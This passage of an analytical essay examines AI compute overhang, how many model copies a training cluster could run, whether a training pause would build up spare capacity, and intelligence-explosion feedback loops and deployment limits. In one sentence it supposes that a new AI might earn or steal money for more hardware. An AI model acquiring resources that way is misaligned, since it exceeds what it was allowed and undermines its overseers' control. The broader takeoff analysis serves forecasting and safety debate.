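People have since used the term in many ways. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that the most common definition among the writer's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The essay calls this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. *Computing Overhang*, a LessWrong reference page, uses the term for new algorithms that exploit existing computers far more efficiently, so the spare capacity comes from better software.

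Even when people mean hardware, they can be referring to any of three quantities of very different sizes. The table gives rough figures for a leading developer. The chip figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the last row refers back to the ceilings of Ho and colleagues and of Lloyd.

| | Size | When a developer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already installed | 7 to 10 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | At once, if the present users give them up |
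| Chips that money could buy within six months | At most about 70 percent of the world's existing stock | On delivery |
| Headroom that physics leaves open | About 150-fold for silicon at 16 bits, over 20 OOMs for Lloyd's limits | After somebody designs and builds new kinds of chip |

The first row follows from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips. The second assumes that the world's stock keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, and that one buyer gets every new chip. Somebody who has just written new software could use only these two quantities, because the third, though far larger, consists of machines that don't exist.

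An AI developer can gain computing power quickly by signing a contract to rent chips that are already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Building the same capacity would have taken a year or more.

### How many copies one training cluster could run

A developer that has just trained a model already has one large set of chips, the ones it used for training. The number of tokens these chips could produce is

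tokens per second = training FLOP ÷ (training time × FLOP per token)

For example, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs machines that perform about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If the finished model has 100 billion active parameters, it needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same machines could produce about 6 × 10⁸ tokens per second. That is enough to run about 60 million copies at 10 tokens per second each, which is faster than most people read.

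This calculation doesn't use Landauer's or Lloyd's bounds. It has no term for temperature, energy or the speed of light. It also doesn't depend on the chips' energy efficiency, because the power supply used for the training run can also run the copies. If Landauer's bound were a thousand times higher or lower, the answer would still be 60 million.

The number is so large because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it, a difference that *Measuring hardware overhang* identifies as a source of overhang. Sandberg, whose argument left this out, expected an AI limited by hardware to arrive with little room for copies. That would be true if running the AI were the most expensive step. Today training is, so even a developer that spends all its money on chips can run a great many copies once training is done. The copies need no training of their own because, as Genewein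 and colleagues point out, developers can duplicate an AI's memory as exactly as its code.

The example overstates the number of copies in two ways. The first is that its model is probably too small. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of data, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process 1.7 quadrillion tokens to use 10²⁷ FLOP, dozens of times more than the makers of open models report. A developer with that much computation would probably train a larger model. With a trillion active parameters, the same machines could run only 6 million copies.

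The second is memory. For every token it writes, a model has to fetch its stored notes on the conversation so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, a large open model, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. If arithmetic were the only limit, the rack could process about 8 million tokens per second. But the notes on a conversation of 8,500 tokens take up about 280 megabytes, and Epoch AI finds that real systems reach only about 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. Fetching the notes would therefore limit the rack to around 620,000 tokens per second, about a thirteenth of what the arithmetic alone would allow.

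Software optimizations recover some of this loss, but the model also has to process its input before it produces any output. Taking all of these effects into account, Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens of output per second when each request contains 8,000 tokens of input, and much less for longer requests. The table applies the same losses to the 60 million copies.

| Input for every 1,000 tokens written | Loss compared with arithmetic alone | Copies in the example |
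|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20-fold | 3 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 70-fold | 900,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 800-fold | 70,000 |

These figures are probably somewhat low, because the training rate in the example already allows for chips running below peak speed, and a copy that kept its notes between requests would have less to reread. Still, the last row best matches how AI agents work on long software projects, and its figure is nearly a thousand times smaller than the headline number.

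Published estimates fall in the same wide range. In an interview quoted in *Counting AGIs*, the researcher Tom Davidson said that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at 10 words per second, and he expected that number to rise tenfold with each generation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of an AI model at 50 times human thinking speed. That forecast also relies on large gains from better algorithms.

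One copy of an AI system does not necessarily do as much work as one person, though. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the number of tokens OpenAI's systems process in a day with the number a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. Its October 2025 estimate is about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks AI could already do at that time.

### Less room to grow than in 2014

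In the discussion of the reading guide, Grace objected to Bostrom's argument. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly make up for poor software, it would be surprising if a project reached human-level AI without already using a lot of it. She thought developers would probably have used up any overhang by then. Another participant suggested two ways this objection could fail. The right algorithm might not work at all until it suddenly did, or the new AI might earn or steal the money for more hardware. The participant thought the second possibility would matter only for a tiny project, not for a large government-funded one.

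Events since then have mostly supported Grace's argument. An AI project that spent $10 million on hardware in 2014 could in principle have grown a thousandfold for $10 billion, which a large company or government could afford. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026. A thousandfold increase from there would cost $50 trillion, about 40 percent of the world's annual economic output.

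Developers could also get more computing power from chips that others are using. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But this source is shrinking too. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a 20 percent share and keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories make chips.

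The chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. It estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. A developer that wanted to run millions of copies for its own research would have to take chips away from paying customers or from its next training run. It might well do so if the copies were valuable enough. AI Impacts' definition only requires that owners can divert the hardware, so these chips would still count as overhang, but using them would cost the developer the revenue they would otherwise have earned.

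So the overhang that Bostrom described, in which a project suddenly multiplies its hardware many times, looks much smaller than it did in 2014, but the number of copies a developer can run on its existing hardware has grown. A small team with a far cheaper method would be an exception, because the whole rental market would be an overhang for that team, just as it would have been in 2014.

### Would a pause in training build one up?

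Since 2023, most of the argument about overhang has concerned proposals to pause AI development. If governments banned larger training runs for several years and chips improved in the meantime, developers could jump straight to much larger runs once the ban was lifted. AI might then advance faster than if nobody had paused, and safety researchers would have less time to study each generation of models before the next arrived.

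A commenter on the essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computation. The commenter reasoned that Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times as good as its predecessor at running AI models, and that three more generations would each improve as much. The estimate is much too high. Nvidia's graphics cards have come out about two years apart, so three generations take six years. At the 49 percent annual improvement that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, a billion dollars would buy 3.3 times as much computation after three years.

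Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted progress in 1939, and the record hardly moved until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Rapid progress followed for two years, but it fell short of the earlier trend and soon stopped again.

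A commenter on AI Impacts' blog explains why such cases might be rare without that making AI any safer. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so a pause leaves nothing to catch up with, but AI may depend mainly on computation, "which will keep getting cheaper regardless" of a pause. This considerably weakens Heninger's historical evidence, since few of the technologies in his graphs depended so heavily on a single purchased input.

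His stronger argument is that a pause would take away much of the money that makes chips better. AI is a major market for Nvidia's chips and the only market for Google's TPUs. Racing cars, by contrast, buy almost no jet engines, so engines improved whether or not anyone was chasing the speed record. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, extends the argument from chips to everything else developers would need for a quick recovery, including factories, software tools and people entering the field.

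The size of the overhang depends on how far spending falls. The table starts from a stock of chips that had been growing 3.3-fold a year and assumes that nobody retires any.

| Spending on AI chips during a three-year pause | Computation per dollar | Installed capacity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 70 percent a year | Rises 1.5-fold a year | 19 times |
| Stays level | Rises 1.5-fold a year | 6 times |
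| Halves, then stays level | Rises 1.5-fold a year | 3.5 times |
| Stays level | Doesn't improve | 3 times |
| Halves, then stays level | Doesn't improve | 2 times |
| Stops, because the pause covers chips | – | Unchanged |

The reply about demand was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. A ban on large training runs would leave developers free to sell the models they already had, and customers want far more tokens than they did three years ago. Chip sales might barely fall in the first year, but they would probably weaken later, because some of today's investment is a bet on better models that a ban would make less attractive. A pause that covers training alone seems likely to lead to an outcome between the first and third rows.

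Even in the case shown in the first row, AI would not immediately return to its earlier path. Training computation has been growing fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. Developers would have to devote a much larger share of their chips to a single training run to make up the difference.

Developers would also lack practice after a pause. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer has already done one of 10²⁷. He contrasts two simple models of what follows a pause. In one, developers return to the curve they would have been on without it. In the other, they resume from where they stopped at the old speed, so the pause delays all later progress by its own length. He expects the result to fall somewhere between the two.

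The speed of the recovery matters as much as its size. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who fear an overhang often expect the last stage before superintelligence to take only a couple of years even without a pause. For a pause to leave safety researchers with less time, developers would have to use up the overhang within months. The practical problems of very large training runs would make that hard, though it would be easier if the chips were already installed and serving customers.

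An overhang does harm only if a pause ends suddenly or developers evade it. Stein-Perlman lists several things that could end a pause suddenly, such as an expiry date, a court ruling or alarm about a foreign rival. A ceiling on training runs that rose a little each year would release the spare capacity gradually, and a policy that made computation more expensive would not create spare capacity.

Governments could also include chips in the pause. In 2010, Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law and asked who would want to. It would still be unpopular, but it would now involve relatively few companies, because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, ASML makes most of the critical chipmaking machines, and three firms make most of the memory. The hard part would be getting China to agree, since Huawei has strong reasons to keep making chips.

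### When physics would matter

A physical ceiling could prevent an overhang from building up during a pause only if it stopped chips from improving, and no such ceiling is close. At the recent pace, energy efficiency would a little more than double in a three-year pause, and ordinary silicon would take nearly 20 years to reach its limit.

Suppose, though, that silicon reached its limit on the first day of a pause and no other technology was ready to replace it. If spending stayed level and computation per dollar stopped improving, installed capacity would still triple in three years, compared with a sixfold increase if chips had kept improving. Factories would keep making the same chip, and each year's output would add to the stock. Chips might also get cheaper if Nvidia's profit margins fell.

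## Takeoff driven by AI research: how far and how fast

A hardware overhang would let a developer run many copies of an AI system at once. If those copies can do AI research, they can improve their own software and later their chips, which gives the developer more and better researchers for the next round. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Its size depends on how much AI can improve before it reaches a ceiling, and its speed depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

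### Adding up the headroom

Forethought's research note on physical limits measures how far AI could advance in terms of effective compute and divides that total among three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. The gains from the three loops multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

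| Feedback loops running | Headroom added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Software and chip technology | 6 OOMs | 18 OOMs |
| All three, with energy captured on Earth | 5 OOMs | 23 OOMs |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 9 OOMs | 32 OOMs |

The estimate of 6 orders of magnitude for chip technology comes from Landauer's bound, assuming ten erasures per FLOP. Assuming 3,000 erasures would reduce it to about 4. Forethought sets aside regulation and other human constraints. It calls the work a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

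The software figure comes from comparing AI training with human learning. Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, which assumes a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years. GPT-6 didn't exist when the note came out in March 2025, so Forethought assumes it would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, which would make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in training were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, so better software could reduce the computation needed for training by at least 5 OOMs.

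A learning method could also be much better than the brain's. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements of this kind, which brings its total to between 9 and 15, and it uses the midpoint of 12.

The first 5 OOMs therefore depend on a guess about how much compute it would take to train an AI system able to take over AI research. Leading models take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Ostrovsky's figure. If the system needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap between it and the brain would be 3 OOMs, and the midpoint of the total would fall from 12 to 10. Estimates of the brain's speed also differ by a factor of about 10,000, which could move the total by 2 OOMs in either direction. The other 4 to 10 OOMs are a judgement about how good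 a learning method could be, and aren't derived from any physical law. The largest number on Earth's side of the table is therefore the one least based on physics.

Software might also need bigger computers to keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent methods help large training runs more than small ones, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, algorithms eventually reach a point where further improvements don't help without more hardware, and a software loop on fixed chips would stall far short of 12 OOMs. They also give a good reply, which is that researchers have looked for methods that suit large runs because their computers kept growing, and an AI system confined to fixed hardware would have reason to look for different ones.

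### Covering the land with solar panels

The 5 OOMs for chip production are easier to check. Forethought estimated that data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of their use, so AI's share of all electricity was 0.1 to 0.3 percent. It supposes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could raise the total energy people capture 3,000-fold:

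100 × 3,000 = 300,000, or a little over 5 OOMs

Real solar panels could not supply a 3,000-fold increase, which would require 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Panels that convert 25 percent of the light would yield less than half of the required power even if they covered every continent and ocean.

A direct calculation still gives about 5 OOMs. Panels of that kind over all the Earth's land would generate roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ watts. A fifth of this is about 100,000 times the average power draw of the AI data centres in Epoch AI's records, which is about 14 gigawatts. Forethought's result is about right because a second error roughly offsets the first. The calculation multiplies AI's share of electricity by the growth in total energy, although electricity is only a small part of the energy people use now.

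But a world at this ceiling would have no room for farms or cities, and the panels would warm it by roughly 1.5 to 4°C. At Colossus 2's price per watt, the computing equipment would cost about 50 quadrillion dollars, or 400 years of the world's economic output. Robots that built chips and panels cheaply could lower that price, and Forethought assumes such robots exist in its chip production loop.

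The last 9 orders of magnitude come from using all the power the Sun emits, which is about two billion times what reaches the Earth. This would require surrounding the Sun with collectors.

### When progress speeds itself up

AI can be far from its limits and still advance slowly. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that raising an input by 1 percent raises the output by 2 percent.

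Suppose that algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. AI then becomes more capable, which helps researchers find the next improvement, but the easiest improvements are now gone. If the rate of discovery rises by more than 1 percent after both effects, growth speeds up. If it rises by less, growth slows down, and at exactly 1 percent growth stays exponential. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this into a product of three terms:

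return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises about 6.5 points each time training computation grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points for each tenfold increase, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. The last term is therefore 6.5, so the middle term has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15 percent.

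Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return at 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. A return of 15 percent would have required a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and human labour is only one part of research, so the true return was probably below 9 percent.

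That figure is an average, though, and the return is rising. If productivity grew only 10 percent in total over the first eight points, it must have grown by more than 15 percent a point over the last eight to quadruple overall, and the loop would already have passed the threshold. Tests of AI research decisions also suggest that the return is rising. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

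The threshold is as uncertain as the return. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Putting each into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives very different requirements:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 42% |
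| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 18% |
| 3-fold (their central figure) | 15% |
| 10-fold (highest estimate) | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a 9 percent return would be enough. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise every number in the right-hand column. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

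### More researchers and better ones

The ECI combines two kinds of improvement that may not be interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computation. An intelligence explosion requires both. Greater efficiency alone supplies more automated researchers, but they soon have to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do, and greater capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

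Earlier models left this out because they treated research as a single quantity. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli measures the returns on improvements in capability and efficiency by how many times each doubles when total past research doubles. Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their likely ranges, and 49 percent of the runs ended in an explosion. That share was zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

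The capability estimate relies on measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, made by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Tadepalli used a doubling time of four to seven months for task length. METR has since put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The shorter doubling time makes the capability condition easier to meet but changes the overall odds less, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the runs.

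An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. It concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, without any more computing power. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is also above the threshold of 1, but only slightly. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, so the 49 percent chance of an explosion assumes that a shortage of it won't slow research.

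### Revenue that buys more chips

These estimates hold the number of chips fixed, but a developer with better AI can sell it and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition. Training on more chips also makes AI more capable, so the loop could sustain an acceleration even if algorithms never improved. If every 2.7-fold increase in computation adds 6.5 ECI points, the loop would sustain an acceleration if each extra point raised the chip budget by about 15 percent.

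One company can plausibly do better than that for a while. If each point of ECI corresponds to 15 percent more revenue, the fivefold rise in Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 would correspond to a gain of 11 or 12 points, whereas Anthropic's models had taken more than a year to gain 16.

The whole industry will find this harder than a single firm would. Cunningham and colleagues' version for a single firm assumes that the firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price. When all developers' revenues are rising, they bid against each other for the same chips, and the total supply grows only as fast as factories and data centres do. Building these can take years. Local opposition can add to the delay, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

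Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the economic loop together with a technological one, in which research in each field makes research in other fields more productive. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite. The model has no ceiling on output, so the six years are best read as an estimate of how soon growth could become extremely fast.

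The choice of loop also matters in the simulation because a small amount of automation outside software helps start growth that software might not sustain by itself. That growth then depends on the physical economy, where things take time to build.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The main dispute about a software explosion is how much this would slow research. Optimists expect the extra researchers to design better experiments and run fewer of them. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test each idea on a large model.

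Economists describe the disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can replace staff with computing power. They collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during that time. If labs can easily substitute it for people, they should have shifted their spending towards it, and they did. The estimated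 elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

As leading models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a lab could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs still spent a growing share of their money on computation, as buyers do when they can't do without something. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

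In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software explosion unless discoveries make later discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone would set one off, which they consider implausible. So the two ways of counting give opposite answers to the main question, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right.

Better data might settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a lab can run the same every year, although the second model depends on how that number changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in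 2024, which is 27 times Whitfill and Wu's ratio. If the error were the same every year, it would cancel out of Whitfill and Wu's calculation. But when estimates of the ratio differ this much for one lab in one year, nobody can be confident that it stayed constant for a decade.

Even if the pessimistic estimate is right, a limited supply of chips might not stop the takeoff. A researcher who can predict how a large model will behave from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if AI researchers kept getting better at it, they could run more and more useful experiments on the same chips.

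Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This is a convincing answer to a shortage of people, but a less convincing one to a shortage of chips unless the automated economy also builds more chips. That is possible in the economic loop but not in a software-only explosion.

An experiment would be more informative than another ten years of accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

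### A million researchers at once

Limits on how much research can be done in parallel could leave automated researchers idle, as could a shortage of chips. Doubling the number of factories doubles output, but doubling the number of research teams may not, because two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the usual growth models allow for some duplication but still assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in the next ten minutes, because they have to try changes, test them and learn from the results.

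At any given time, then, there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools raise the limit. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly such tools improve:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
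|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | A slower explosion |
| Just enough to sustain exponential growth | Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating |

AI research has two obstacles of this kind. First, the steps of a training run have to happen in sequence. A lab with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred experiments at once, but it needs faster chips to finish a single one much sooner. Second, a million researchers have to coordinate to avoid repeating each other's work and to combine what they find.

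Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experimental records and don't need years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. But identical copies have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Some early evidence comes from a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding gains at an estimated $2,500 per 1 percent. The agent's results come from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer. The results show diminishing returns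 to spending on one agent, so they don't directly measure how well a large team of agents would work. To test that, Trammell proposes giving growing numbers of agents the same problem and the same amount of time.

Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and mainly disputes how people usually predict when it will happen. The number of copies that a training cluster might run, 60 million, is therefore a poor guide to how much research would speed up.

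Ord reaches a related conclusion by considering how long each round of the feedback loop takes. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second. A round of AI research can take months or years. If that time stays fixed, progress can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then. For example, only four six-month rounds fit into two years. Growth towards a singularity requires the rounds to keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero.

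### Joining distance and speed

A simple model shows how much a distant ceiling affects progress along the way. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms, which multiply to 11 and which they round down. Suppose that growth starts at this rate of 1 OOM a year and falls in proportion to the remaining headroom:

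growth per year = 1 OOM × (1 − OOMs gained ÷ ceiling)

The total gain after t years is then

ceiling × (1 − e^(−t ÷ ceiling))

| Ceiling | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 12 OOMs | 1.8 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 32 OOMs | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.6 |

Raising the ceiling from 6 to 32 orders of magnitude (OOMs) increases the final level of effective compute by a factor of 10²⁶ but adds only about 0.2 OOMs to the gain in the first two years. The weak steps in Forethought's calculation therefore have very little effect on progress in those two years, though they greatly affect where it ends.

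This holds as long as growth is slow compared with the distance to the ceiling. If AI research raises the starting rate, the ceiling starts to slow growth sooner. The next table shows the gain after two years.

| Starting rate | Ceiling of 6 OOMs | Ceiling of 12 OOMs | Ceiling of 32 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 OOMs a year | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 OOMs a year | 5.8 | 9.7 | 14.9 |

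The middle row shows a threefold acceleration. In a METR survey from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Even with that acceleration, the starting rate matters more over two years than the ceiling. At 10 OOMs a year the ceiling largely determines the outcome, but reaching that rate would require AI research to overcome shortages of chips for experiments, limits on parallel work and the time each round of research takes.

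The model assumes that a single limit slows all progress smoothly. But some parts of AI development have their own limits, and a few of these are close. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two steps of a process use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, eliminating that step's computation would only double the efficiency of the whole process.

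AI is likely to first improve the parts that are easiest to test, and progress could speed up sharply before stalling on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Its first few months would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

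## The most capable system that could be deployed

Faster AI research could produce a system that almost nobody can afford to use. The most capable system that could be deployed therefore depends partly on how many people it has to serve.

A developer that wants to build a system once, to show that it works, is limited by the cost of training and the experiments that lead up to it. Running the finished model a few times usually adds little to that cost, since the chips used for training could run a great many copies.

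A system for a few users has to be worth its price on every task. The developer has already paid for training, so the limit is the cost per task, which can be high. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a benchmark called ARC-AGI. At that price, an AI system would be too expensive for answering email, but it could be a bargain for a drug company deciding which compound to take into clinical trials.

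A widely sold system needs a low price and enough chips to serve all its users at once, so total computing capacity is the limit. If a system needs 1,000 H100s for each person it is serving, Colossus 2, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could serve 1,500 people at a time. Serving a million would take about 670 such sites. Training cost matters least in this case, because a billion-dollar training run shared among 100 million people comes to $10 each.

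### A condition for deployment

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds a capacity limit to a model in which AI speeds up AI research. Capability runs from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the most the current approach can achieve), with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

Burtsev's condition for self-sustaining acceleration is close to Cunningham and colleagues', but takes the form of a reproduction number, similar to the one for an epidemic:

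reproduction number = share of gains that reach the next system × strength of feedback ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The threshold is again 1. In the scenario Burtsev uses to study hardware, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back before the software reaches AGI, which takes 12.9 years. Superintelligence follows 11.8 years later.

Those dates assume that data centres keep up. Burtsev then adds the condition that a capability can be deployed only if

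computation it requires ≤ computation that infrastructure supports

In Burtsev's model, the computation required rises exponentially with capability, and superintelligence needs 100 times as much as AGI. Computing capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28 percent a year. Burtsev tries values of 8, 2 and 0.75 for headroom, which is capacity divided by the computation required when the software reaches AGI.

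Infrastructure capacity grows 19-fold while the software advances from AGI to superintelligence, which needs 100 times the capacity that AGI does. With headroom of 8, capacity reaches about 154 times what AGI required, so developers could deploy a superintelligence as soon as they had the software. With headroom of 2, it reaches only 38 times, and they would have to wait 3.8 years after the software was ready. With headroom of 0.75, they would have to wait to deploy even AGI.

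All these numbers are assumptions. Burtsev chose them to illustrate the model and says they don't estimate what AGI or superintelligence would need. The growth rate is also far below the recent one. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Putting that rate into Burtsev's formulas removes nearly all of the delay:

| Headroom at AGI | Delay to AGI, 28% growth | Delay to superintelligence, 28% growth | Delay to AGI, 2.6-fold growth | Delay to superintelligence, 2.6-fold growth |
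|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | None | None |
| 2 | None | 3.8 years | None | None |
| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years | Under 4 months | None |

Faster software progress leaves less time to build infrastructure. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, superintelligence follows AGI in 0.45 years, which is almost no time to build. Even with headroom of 8, deployment would lag the software by nearly ten years at 28 percent growth and by more than two years at 2.6-fold growth. So infrastructure is most likely to hold back deployment in the fast takeoffs that people worry about most.

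The model probably oversimplifies by letting software keep improving on schedule while hardware falls behind. AI systems can't do research without enough hardware to run them, so a serious shortage would slow software progress too. Burtsev acknowledges that computation can also strengthen the feedback or shorten development cycles, but leaves this out of the hardware scenarios.

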